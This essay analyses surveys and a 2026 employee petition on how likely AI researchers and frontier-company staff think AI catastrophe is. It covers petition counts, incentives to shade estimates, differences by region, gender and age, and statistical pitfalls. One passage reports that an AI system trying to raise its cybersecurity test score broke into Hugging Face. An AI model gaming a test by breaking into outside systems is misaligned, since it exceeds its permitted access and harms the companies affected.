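No published survey seems to have put a catastrophe question to a representative sample of frontier company staff. However, Pacing the Frontier (2026), a very large petition released on July 28, warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research.

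The list had 1,134 signatures when a GitHub user copied it on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The count had passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and was 1,386 by September. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed.

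The 1,386 signatories asked for the ability to slow down in case it becomes necessary. A person who puts the danger at 1% might well want that, so a signature doesn't imply a high estimate of catastrophe. Precautions are popular even among researchers with modest estimates. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Some people who put the danger at 80% might also refuse to sign, because they think the request is too weak or don't trust the US government to carry it out.

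Comments from some signatories confirm that they had different things in mind. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, supported the idea but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. Only Gao's comment comes close to an estimate, and he gave no number.

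A signature could be only weak evidence that an employee has a high estimate. Suppose that half of a company's employees have estimates above 10%, and that 60% of them sign, as do 40% of the rest. Then 60% of the signatories have estimates above 10%, compared with 50% of all employees. Nobody knows the real figures, so a signature could be much stronger evidence than this, or even weaker.

The counts for each company are also hard to interpret. Google is far larger than Anthropic and supplied far fewer signatures, but most of its employees don't work on frontier AI. Employees may also find it easier to sign when their chief executive has signed. The list includes recruiters, salespeople and a content producer as well as researchers.

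Recent events may also have led people to sign. Around that time, an AI system trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and says it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. People may have signed the petition as much out of alarm at such news as out of a settled view, and the 2023 surveys of academics and industry researchers took place long before the breach.

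A few signatories have given estimates elsewhere. Amodei's is 10–25%, and that of Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, is above 10%. In September 2026 Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. All three estimates are above the 5% median for AI researchers. But Hubinger and Nanda work on safety, and Amodei helped to found a company that presents safety as its purpose. If an employee thinks the risk is 0.1%, neither the employee nor a newspaper has much reason to publicise that estimate.

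### Views on the pace of AI

Surveys have also asked the wider research community how fast AI should advance. In 2023, AI Impacts asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future: 35% chose slower progress, 39% faster progress, and 27% the current speed. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reported that in the UCL survey of summer 2024, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% were in favor. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

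The three results are poor evidence that researchers became more cautious over these three years, because the questions differed, though researchers may well have done so given how much AI improved. Only a handful of companies do "frontier development", and an academic might want those companies to slow down while hoping that the rest of the field speeds up. The 2023 question had no option to stop, and it asked about a change that would affect every project equally, which removes the common objection that a slowdown would only give the lead to somebody less careful.

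We also can't infer how likely someone thinks catastrophe is from their preference for slower progress. They might want more time because they worry about jobs or deepfakes. Another person might put the chance of extinction at 20% and still want development to continue, because they think AI could cure diseases or that a halt would be impossible to enforce.

### Do company staff have reasons to shade their estimates?

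Some critics accuse people at frontier companies of understating the danger, because an honest estimate would make their work hard to defend and might bring regulations that reduce the value of their shares. Others accuse them of overstating it, because the danger makes their products seem extraordinarily powerful and strict rules might keep smaller rivals out of the market. Both incentives exist, but they matter here only if either has a visible effect on the estimates.

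In anonymous surveys, the median estimates of industry and academic researchers are the same. If industry researchers understated the risk, their median should be lower, and if they overstated it, higher. The match is only weak evidence against a strong effect in either direction, because most industry researchers have no frontier model to defend or advertise.

If people hide their worry, they should give higher numbers when nobody can identify them. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 in protest at the race with OpenAI, said that many colleagues in the industry privately fear AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", Common Dreams reported. That is one person's account of other people's private opinions, given while criticizing their employers. In Bensinger's survey, the 17 people who didn't name their employer had a mean of 44.6%, compared with 27.8% for those who named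 one other than MIRI. This is slight evidence that people hide their worry, but some of the 17 may have been MIRI staff. If four of them were, and answered like their colleagues, the mean for the other 13 would be about 34%, and chance could easily explain the remaining gap.

One reader of that survey had felt odd giving 65% to things they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%, even in a survey they remembered as anonymous. Others thought that a low but worrying number makes a person sound like a sober scientist and a high one like a prophet of doom. The pressure to give a low estimate may be stronger in AI research generally. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of the 671 researchers asked said that other people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher with a high estimate might expect such colleagues to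 think less of them. But one reader pointed out that if anonymity reliably raised estimates, the earlier anonymous surveys should also have produced high numbers, and their numbers were notably lower than those in Bensinger's survey.

On the petition's first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. This may be a sign that some worried about how their employers would react, although some may just have wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

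MIRI's staff were far more pessimistic than OpenAI's, although MIRI sells no AI products, so the highest estimates don't come from the people with the most commercial reason to exaggerate. Nonprofits also have an incentive to exaggerate, since donors are more likely to support work on a large danger than a small one. One reader of Bensinger's survey, who had done some AI-related work, admitted that higher estimates made this work seem more important.

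Some employees' statements also count against the advertising theory. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Hubinger posted in support while still leading alignment science at Anthropic. It is hard to see how telling customers that your employer is risking their lives would help sales. Hubinger did add that "the risk from present models is low", which is the most convenient message for a company because it suggests that current products are safe and later ones will be immensely powerful. But a sincere person who thought the danger would come from more capable systems would say the same thing.

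The theory is more plausible for executives who call for government restraint, since companies in the lead might like everyone's progress to be frozen. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China had called the campaign a "Cold War tactic" and that outside experts questioned whether a slowdown made sense. But a company that sincerely feared catastrophe would ask for much the same thing. If it stopped alone, its competitors would carry on, so only a rule that binds everyone would reduce the danger. We therefore can't tell from the request which motive a company has.

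Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to explain as marketing. The essay *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers promise to step away from work on AI capabilities for some months if enough of their peers at all the frontier companies promise the same. The proposal is modelled on the moratorium on mirror life, in which biologists gave up research they had pioneered because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. A researcher who only wanted to make the technology sound impressive would have little reason to join, since the pledge could mean giving up months of work. Sincere researchers wouldn't have to give up that work unless enough others did too, so a refusal to join would be somewhat more informative than a refusal to quit alone.

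## Do estimates differ by region, gender, age or politics?

A researcher's employer and citation count are poor predictors of how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Where they studied seems at first to be a better predictor. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a median probability of 10% to human extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment, compared with 5% for those with degrees from Europe or North America.

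The same researchers also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, assuming that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. The medians for an extremely bad outcome were identical.

| Median probability, assuming HLMI | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
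| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Grace and colleagues don't list Europe separately here, so "elsewhere" presumably includes it.

### Do researchers from Asia see twice the danger?

Extinction is the example given of an extremely bad outcome, so one person can't consistently give 10% to extinction or disempowerment and only 5% to all extremely bad outcomes, unless they think people could live fairly well under the permanent control of machines. There is no obvious reason why researchers from Asia would hold that view more often than others.

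The medians make the answers to the two questions look more contradictory than they are. People tend to answer in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so a group's median is about 10% if slightly more than half its members answer 10% or higher, and about 5% if slightly fewer than half do. Across the three versions of the extinction question, roughly 46.5% of all respondents answered at least 10%. If the share among researchers from Asia was 3.5 points higher, their median would be about 10% instead of 5%. On the five-outcome question, only 38% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, so the share among researchers from Asia would have to be 12 points higher for their median to reach 10%.

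If the Asian share was six points above average on both questions, the median would be 10% on one and 5% on the other, as in the survey. A small, consistent regional difference could therefore produce both results.

The regional differences could also be due to chance. Grace and colleagues don't say how many people each regional median is based on, or which versions of the extinction question the medians cover. The question about the date of HLMI was answered by 624 people with degrees from Asia, 499 from Europe, 414 from North America and 72 from other regions. If Asia supplied the same proportion of answers about extinction, that would be about 960 people across all three versions, or 480 on the most general one. If there were no real difference between regions, the Asian median would still reach 10% by chance about one time in ten with 480 people, and about one time in 70 with 960.

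If the difference is real, the format of the five-outcome question may partly hide it. Researchers from Asia gave more probability to good outcomes, which left less for bad ones, while the extinction question had no such limit. They may expect AI to have larger effects in both directions, but the evidence for this is thin. The table suggests that they aren't more pessimistic in general, because their medians for both good outcomes were five points higher than North Americans'.

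### The regional gap in timelines

Regions differ much more clearly on when HLMI will arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first AI Impacts survey, run in 2016, found that respondents from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while North Americans gave the same chance within 74 years. For the two countries with the most respondents, the medians were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Only 259 people answered this question. Judging by the regional shares of all respondents, about 80 of them had studied in Asia and 65 in North America.

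The researchers also ran a regression to compare regions while holding gender, citations, seniority and the wording of the question constant. It used the logarithm of the number of years until HLMI, and the coefficient for North America compared with Asia was 1.05. This means North Americans predicted that HLMI was about 2.9 (e^1.05) times as many years away as respondents from Asia did, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 4.3. For Europeans, the ratio to Asia was about 1.7.

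Forecasts for particular jobs were less consistent.

| Years until a 50% chance of automation (2016) | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Respondents from Asia and North America almost agreed on when truck driving, which seemed within reach of existing technology, would be automated, but their estimates for all occupations were 64 years apart. They may therefore have disagreed more about how far to extend the trend than about how well AI was doing in 2016. These figures are rough. Respondents from Asia expected all occupations to be automated before AI researchers were, which is impossible because AI research is an occupation. Only 97 people answered the question about all occupations,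 perhaps 30 of whom had studied in Asia and 25 in North America.

Researchers from Asia also expected HLMI significantly sooner than North Americans did in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023 their date was 11 years earlier than that of all other regions combined. Most of the fall in the gap from 44 years to 11 comes from two changes other than growing agreement between regions.

First, the 44-year gap compares Asia only with North America, the region with the latest dates. Combining the 2016 regression with the number of respondents from each region gives a gap of roughly 26 years between Asia and everyone else. Second, respondents in general now expect HLMI sooner: the aggregate forecast was 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023. If the regions had disagreed by the same proportion in both years, the 26-year gap would have shrunk to about 14 years. Only the remaining fall, from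 14 years to 11, suggests that the regions moved closer together, and it is too small to trust in such a rough calculation.

The earlier dates can't explain much of the higher extinction median, because two of the three versions of the extinction question had no deadline.

### Where people studied and where they work

All these comparisons use the region of a person's first degree. The 2016 survey used this as a stand-in for country of origin, while acknowledging that many of the respondents from Asia were by then studying or working elsewhere. For example, an engineer who graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing and has worked at Google in California for 15 years counts as Asian.

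Grouping researchers by where they took their first degree could hide an effect of where they work. Suppose estimates depend entirely on where people work, and half of the researchers who studied in Asia have moved to North America. Comparing people by first degree would then show only half the true gap between people working in the two regions. "Asia" also combines China, India, Japan and many other countries whose public debates about AI may have little in common.

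Asking people where they work avoids some of these problems. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on risks and worries from the University College London survey of summer 2024. The 4,260 respondents worked in at least 92 countries, including the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%), and 29% lived in the European Union. About 430 worked in China or India. Researchers in the UK didn't differ substantially from the others on any major issue, which is some evidence that the country where researchers work matters little, at least among Western countries.

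In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 3.4% of the people who gave their greatest worry about AI named existential risk. If researchers in China gave this answer at the same rate, only about ten did, too few for a useful comparison with other countries. The survey was also only in English, so it would have missed researchers in China or India who work mainly in another language.

The sample in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts on AI risk, is even more Western. Of the 211 who gave a region, 91 were in North America, 76 in Europe and 17 in Asia. A percentage near 50% among those 17 has a margin of error of about 24 points. Specialists in AI risk also give some of the highest estimates of catastrophe, so what people call expert opinion may largely be opinion in North America and Europe.

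### Gender and age

Women in the 2023 AI Impacts survey generally expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, both good and bad. Grace and colleagues give no figures for this, and it may rest on very few women. They collected public information on a random sample of 369 respondents, made their best guess at details such as gender, and tested whether these were related to people's answers. Women made up around one in ten of the researchers and were less likely than men to respond, so the sample probably included fewer than 40 women.

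If the difference is real, it doesn't mean that women are more optimistic about AI than men. For example, a man might give 15% to an extremely good outcome and 9% to an extremely bad one, while a woman gives 10% and 5%. Her estimate of catastrophe is lower, but so is her estimate of an extremely good outcome. Like the skeptics in the 2023 debate, who differed from the concerned group in the same way, she thinks a middling world is more likely. She might also be more reluctant than he is to put much probability on extreme outcomes on any subject. Asking the same people about extreme outcomes of another technology would help show whether the pattern is specific to AI.

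Other surveys of experts add little. Women made up 5.4% of respondents in 2016, or about 22 people. The regression found no significant difference between women's and men's dates for HLMI, but the 95% interval runs from about a third as many years to two-thirds more. The survey could easily have missed a large difference in either direction.

The UCL survey had far more women, about 770, or 18% of respondents. Among them, 8% named bias in AI systems as their greatest worry, compared with 4% of the men. Women also agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. Neither result shows that women think extinction is less likely, since a person's greatest worry may not be the worst outcome they think possible.

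The 2026 study of AI risk experts included 71 women and 184 men. That is a large number of women for a study of such specialists, but a difference between men and women would still have to be about 14 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. The headline results of the 2022 forecasting tournament and the newer panel compare superforecasters with experts and the public, but don't break down forecasts by gender or age.

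Grace and colleagues did not report estimates by age, but the year in which respondents started a PhD is a fair substitute. Among those who started by 2003, most of whom must have been over 40 when surveyed, 54.7% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, close to the 57.8% of all respondents who did. The share was 48% among people who had spent 20 or more years in their current field.

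These two groups overlap, but someone who started a physics PhD in 1998 and moved to machine learning in 2015 belongs only to the older cohort. The lower figure for veterans may therefore have more to do with long experience of AI than with age. The 6.7-point gap could also be chance, since neither group is likely to be large.

### How many differences would chance produce?

Researchers usually call a link statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. This is a reasonable standard for one test, but a weak one for many. If someone runs k independent tests and none of the links is real, the probability of at least one significant result is

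P(at least one false finding) = 1 − 0.95^k.

At the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five independent tests and 64% for 20. A researcher who compares catastrophe estimates with 20 irrelevant traits, such as handedness or star sign, will therefore probably find at least one that seems to matter.

Grace and colleagues compared five traits (gender, region, the year people started their PhD, citations, and whether they worked in industry) with beliefs about the date and overall outcome of HLMI. Most traits showed no significant link. If they tested each trait against the date and each of the five outcomes, they ran 30 tests, and chance alone would produce an average of 1.5 significant results at the 5% level. The single finding about women has no published figures and hasn't been repeated in another survey, so it could well be a false positive.

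A simple safeguard against chance findings is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which for 30 tests gives 0.17%. The regional gap in timelines easily meets this stricter threshold. In the 2016 regression, the difference between North America and Asia was five times its standard error, which chance would produce less than once in a million tries. The gap appeared again in 2022 and 2023. The higher extinction median for Asia is not as well supported.

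O'Donovan and colleagues sorted people's worries into 51 categories and compared them by five traits, including gender. That allows 255 tests, although they ran only some of them. Women worried more about bias, and the gap is more than four times its standard error, so it would probably pass even a threshold strict enough for all 255 tests.

Small groups also make even a single comparison unreliable. For the AI experts' median of 3% in the 2022 forecasting tournament, Grace and colleagues cite a 95% interval of 0.49% to 10%. If those 30 or so experts were split by gender or continent, chance alone could easily make the groups' medians differ by a factor of five.

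### Politics and attitudes to technology

Neither Grace and colleagues nor O'Donovan and colleagues break down their results by politics or religion. Bao, Calice and Brossard measured political ideology in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists published in 2025. But they studied views of AI's risks and benefits in general, so even a strong link with ideology might not apply to estimates of catastrophe.

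O'Donovan and colleagues' results are more useful on general attitudes to technology. In their summary, 40.9% of the scientists were "ambivalent", meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, while 20.6% were positive and 9.5% were skeptical. Among the public, 21.2% were ambivalent, 4.4% positive and 25.3% skeptical. Because so many scientists were ambivalent, a researcher's enthusiasm for AI doesn't reliably show whether they fear it.

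Researchers' beliefs about AGI were more closely related to their worries than gender was. In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. People who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Because so few of them named these risks, the people who did may not be the same ones who wanted fast development.

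The nearest evidence on political parties comes from polls of the American public. The University of Wisconsin-Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarized issue, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A year later, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported that worries about AI still crossed party lines. In that poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

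In a national panel from 2023 to 2025, ideology predicted Americans' views of AI scientists much less well than their views of climate scientists (*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*). If politics hardly divides the public on AI, it may not divide researchers much either.

That inference is weak, because researchers and the public see AI very differently. Only 9% of researchers in the UCL survey thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. The American polls also measured worry and opinions about the pace of development, not the probability of catastrophe.

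The lack of a partisan divide may not last. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. If voters adopt their party's position on a slowdown and then adjust their view of the danger to match, a partisan gap could open without any new evidence about AI.

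## Are some people simply more pessimistic about every risk?

Every participant in the 2022 forecasting tournament estimated several dangers, and those who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the estimates were "highly correlated across topics". The large surveys of AI researchers can't show whether the same pattern holds among them, because they cover only AI.

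Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from a general tendency to give high or low estimates for every disaster, rather than from beliefs about AI in particular.

### How to find a common factor

Suppose a person's estimate for each risk depends partly on a general tendency toward pessimism and partly on factors specific to that risk. If two risks share only this tendency, the correlation between them is the product of each one's correlation with the tendency. We can work out how strong the tendency is from the correlations among three such risks, even though we can't observe it directly. The figures below are invented.

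| Invented correlations | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Nuclear war | 0.48 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Pandemics | 0.42 | 0.56 | 1 |

Let a, n and p be the correlations of AI, nuclear war and pandemics with the tendency. Then a × n = 0.48, a × p = 0.42 and n × p = 0.56. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only a:

a² = 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36.

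The tendency, which statisticians call a common factor, therefore accounts for 36% of the variation in these imaginary people's estimates for AI, 64% for nuclear war and 49% for pandemics. The rest of the variation in AI estimates comes from beliefs about AI itself and from random noise.

With only three risks, the method will usually find a common factor whether or not a single tendency exists, because it has three unknowns to fit three correlations. A fourth risk makes a real test possible, because four unknowns then have to fit six correlations. But even a perfect fit wouldn't show what the tendency is.

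### How strong is the link?

The institute's announcement gives no correlation coefficients and doesn't separate experts from superforecasters, so the link may mostly reflect a difference between the two groups. If experts give higher estimates than superforecasters for every risk, combining the groups will produce a correlation even if there is none within either group.

This effect is probably small. Suppose that experts' estimates for both AI and nuclear war are eight times the superforecasters', that the groups are equal in size, and that a typical estimate within each group is either ten times the group's median or a tenth of it. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between the groups would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.17. Few people would call that high, so most of the link must come from differences among individuals within at least one of the groups.

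A correlation between people's estimates of extinction risk from AI and from any cause would be much weaker evidence of general pessimism, because the total includes AI. If estimates for AI and for all other causes combined varied equally and were uncorrelated, the correlation between the AI estimates and the total would still be 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The strength of the link also depends on the scale used for the estimates. In percentage points, the few people with very high estimates affect the correlation most. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between one in a billion and one in a million counts as much as the difference between 0.1% and 100%. A strong correlation on that scale might mostly reflect differences in how comfortable people are writing very small numbers.

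Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every source of risk, including AI. This fits a general tendency, but that tendency could be of almost any kind.

### Gloom, large numbers or a fragile world

People may give high estimates for AI, nuclear war and pandemics for different reasons. A pessimist expects bad things to happen and good things not to. Another person may write 5% for anything that seems very unlikely, good or bad. A third may have concluded that governments cooperate badly and regulation often fails, so civilization is less able to withstand a serious shock than most people assume. These three people would probably answer some other questions differently.

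| Question | Pessimist | Person who gives large numbers | Person who thinks civilization is fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is an extremely good outcome from AI? | Unlikely | Fairly likely | Could say either |
| How likely is death from a bee sting? | Perhaps too high | Too high | About right |
| How close did the Cold War come to nuclear disaster? | Very close | Could say either | Very close |

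The best evidence for a habit of giving large numbers is an experiment in which the public's estimates fell sharply after people saw a list of known rare events. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2% to one in 30 million, and that the median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to one in 15 million. The two estimates fell by similar factors, 600,000 and 750,000, although people had learned nothing new about AI or any other threat to humanity. Differences in how people use small numbers could therefore produce a common factor in their estimates, even if they agree about how dangerous the world is.

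The lower figures aren't necessarily closer to people's real beliefs. When the researchers removed the smallest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, whatever the lowest number was.

Karger cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as an example of the opposite problem. Asked on a New York Times podcast about the chance of AI causing human extinction, Khan claimed to be an optimist and then put it at around 15%. That is five times the median estimate of the tournament's AI experts, so a high estimate doesn't always come from a pessimist.

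It is unclear how far this applies to experts and superforecasters, because by September 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with either group. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect because most experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could be much smaller than it was for the public and still be enormous, such as a thousandfold drop in superforecasters' estimates and a ten-thousandfold drop in experts'.

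### People who expect both extremes

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, and 64% gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad one. Even among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. This is some evidence that high estimates of catastrophe don't come mainly from pessimism, because pessimists should also give low probabilities to extremely good outcomes.

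This result is more striking because dividing 100% among the outcomes should have made high answers at both ends less common. But 5% is a low threshold. A person filling in five boxes might put 5% in each of the extreme ones just to avoid leaving them empty, which would be another case of giving large numbers for unlikely events.

The researchers' general outlook still mattered. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The figure for the whole sample was 58%, which implies about 79% among everyone else. Part of this difference arises because giving the worst outcome a high probability also makes a person more likely to count as pessimistic overall.

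People may also give high probabilities to both very good and very bad outcomes because they expect AI to be extremely powerful. That belief needn't affect their estimates for nuclear war. The 2023 debate fits this explanation, since the concerned group gave much higher probabilities than the skeptics to the best outcomes as well as the worst.

Karger and colleagues found that the tournament participants most worried about AI were extreme only in their long-range forecasts. This seems to be evidence against a simple habit of giving large numbers. But many of the short-term questions asked for quantities, such as test scores or spending on computing, so a habit that affects only tiny probabilities wouldn't have shown up in those answers.

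A reader of the institute's announcement proposed an explanation based on personality. People high in neuroticism, who worry easily, may assume from the start that the world is dangerous. This would affect their estimates of distant disasters but not their forecasts of next year's AI systems. The reader thought openness to unusual ideas might matter even more, because it could lead people to accept arguments about extinction that others dismiss. The reader had no data on participants' personalities, so both suggestions are guesses.

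### Can the risks really be linked?

Critics of the tournament treated the correlations as a sign that participants' moods had influenced their forecasts. Karger replied that the risks themselves might be linked. For example, if governments are bad at cooperating, it is harder to prevent a nuclear war, contain an epidemic or control AI. A person who believes this should give higher estimates for all three.

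Karger thinks it is impossible to tell a belief that the world is fragile from excessive pessimism using the forecasts alone. Both would produce the same estimates, and only someone who knew how fragile the world is could say whether those estimates were too high.

One danger can also cause another. AI might help people make biological weapons, or a major war might make governments rush to build powerful AI. The concerned group in the 2023 debate evidently believed something like this, since its median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe would roughly double if major powers fought a long war.

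These links make a common factor harder to identify. Suppose some people give high estimates for pandemics only because they expect AI to design the pathogens. Their estimates for AI and pandemics will both be high, and a factor analysis will treat that correlation as part of a general tendency toward pessimism, even though their only unusual belief is about AI. To avoid this, researchers could ask people to estimate pandemic risk assuming that AI stops improving.

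### How much disagreement about AI is left?

If estimates for AI and nuclear war are equally correlated with a general tendency toward pessimism, the share of variation in AI estimates that the tendency explains equals the correlation between the two sets of estimates. This is because, if each has a correlation of a with the tendency, both the share explained and the correlation between them are a². Suppose that "highly correlated" means about 0.6. The tendency would then explain up to 60% of the variation in AI estimates. This is an upper limit because it attributes the whole correlation between the two sets of estimates to the tendency.

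Even so, people with the same general outlook would disagree widely. If a typical participant's estimate for AI is 100 times above or below the middle, it would still be about 18 times above or below among people with the same outlook (100^√0.4).

A tendency this strong might also explain less than it seems to about the disagreements that matter most. Superforecasters' estimates for AI spread over many orders of magnitude, mostly below 1%. A common factor might predict well whether someone says one in a million or one in a billion, but poorly whether they say 1% or 20%.

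Comparisons between experts and superforecasters don't show whether some people are more pessimistic about every risk. The ratio between the two groups' medians was about the same for nuclear war as for AI, which could reflect general pessimism. But the nuclear experts and the AI experts were different people, so the ratios would also be about the same if each set of experts worried only about its own subject. Experts and superforecasters agreed closely about natural causes of extinction, such as asteroids, which suggests that any general pessimism matters mainly where people have no historical rate to look up.

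A comparison in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives clearer evidence that people's views are specific to each risk. It puts the superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 next to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, in *The Precipice*, of the chance of existential catastrophe over roughly the next century.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Ord | Ord's estimate divided by theirs |
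|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% | 26 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% | 1.4 |

Ord almost agreed with the superforecasters about nuclear war but differed from them enormously about engineered pathogens. If Ord were simply more pessimistic about every risk, the three ratios should be similar. Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction because it includes disasters that people survive but from which civilization never recovers. This probably raised all of Ord's estimates but is unlikely to explain such different ratios. Ord is only one person, and others with high estimates for AI may be more uniformly pessimistic.

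### What data would settle it?

The individual forecasts from the 2022 tournament are public, so researchers could calculate the correlations separately for experts and superforecasters, using both percentages and ranks. The question about natural extinction would be especially useful, because a person who gives a high estimate despite the long historical record probably gives high estimates for rare events in general.

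Researchers could then check whether AI and nuclear war are still linked among people who gave similar answers about natural extinction. If r(AN) is the correlation between AI and nuclear war, and r(AC) and r(NC) are their correlations with natural extinction, the remaining link is

r = [r(AN) − r(AC) × r(NC)] / √[(1 − r(AC)²) × (1 − r(NC)²)].

With invented correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, the result is about 0.5. In that case, a habit with small numbers would explain only a little of the link.

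Questions with known answers would measure general pessimism about risk more directly. Karger tried one on Rodriguez during the interview, asking about the chance of someone in the United States dying from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, then moved to one in 70,000 after hearing that the chance of death by lightning was about one in 300,000. The true figure for stings is around one in 50,000. Rodriguez's first guess was far too low, so people don't always overestimate rare events.

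To distinguish pessimism from a habit of giving large numbers, researchers would also need to ask the same people how likely they think improbable good events are, such as a cure for most cancers within five years. Karger hopes to ask people how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, which could show whether those worried about AI see civilization as more fragile in general. The 11 skeptics in the 2023 debate had already estimated nuclear and biological risks in the tournament. If the concerned group answered the same questions, researchers could see whether the two groups differ much more on AI than on those risks.

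None of this would show whether people with high estimates are too pessimistic or are right that the world is fragile. Some evidence should arrive in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by then. The tournament also included questions about nuclear weapons causing significant casualties. If people with high long-term estimates for every risk also predicted too many of these nearer disasters, that would suggest they are too pessimistic. But large disasters are rare, and a single pandemic or nuclear attack before 2030 could make the same people look right.

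## Do people who spend longer on the question end with higher estimates?

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median probability of 9% to human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little.

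The first figure is almost twice the second, but the groups may differ only modestly. As with the regional medians, people's preference for round numbers can turn a small difference in answers into a large difference in medians. If 49% of the people who had thought a lot and 42% of those who had thought little answered 10% or more, the medians would be roughly 9% and 5%.

Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as "a lot" of thought. Roughly 280 people (10.3%) said "a great deal", while the combined group of "a lot" and "a great deal" had 1,113, so the group's median mostly reflects people who said "a lot". If estimates keep rising with thought, those who said "a great deal" should have a higher median than the rest of the group. Anyone could check this in the survey's public data.

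### A conflict in the published tables

The survey also asked about the long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence, but the paper's figures on this question contradict each other. One table gives the share of each group that put more than 10% on the best and worst outcomes, and another gives the medians.

| | Thought little (621 people) | Thought a lot (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave more than 10% to an extremely good outcome | 68% | 41% |
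| Gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome | 34% | 71% |
| Median for an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
| Median for an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

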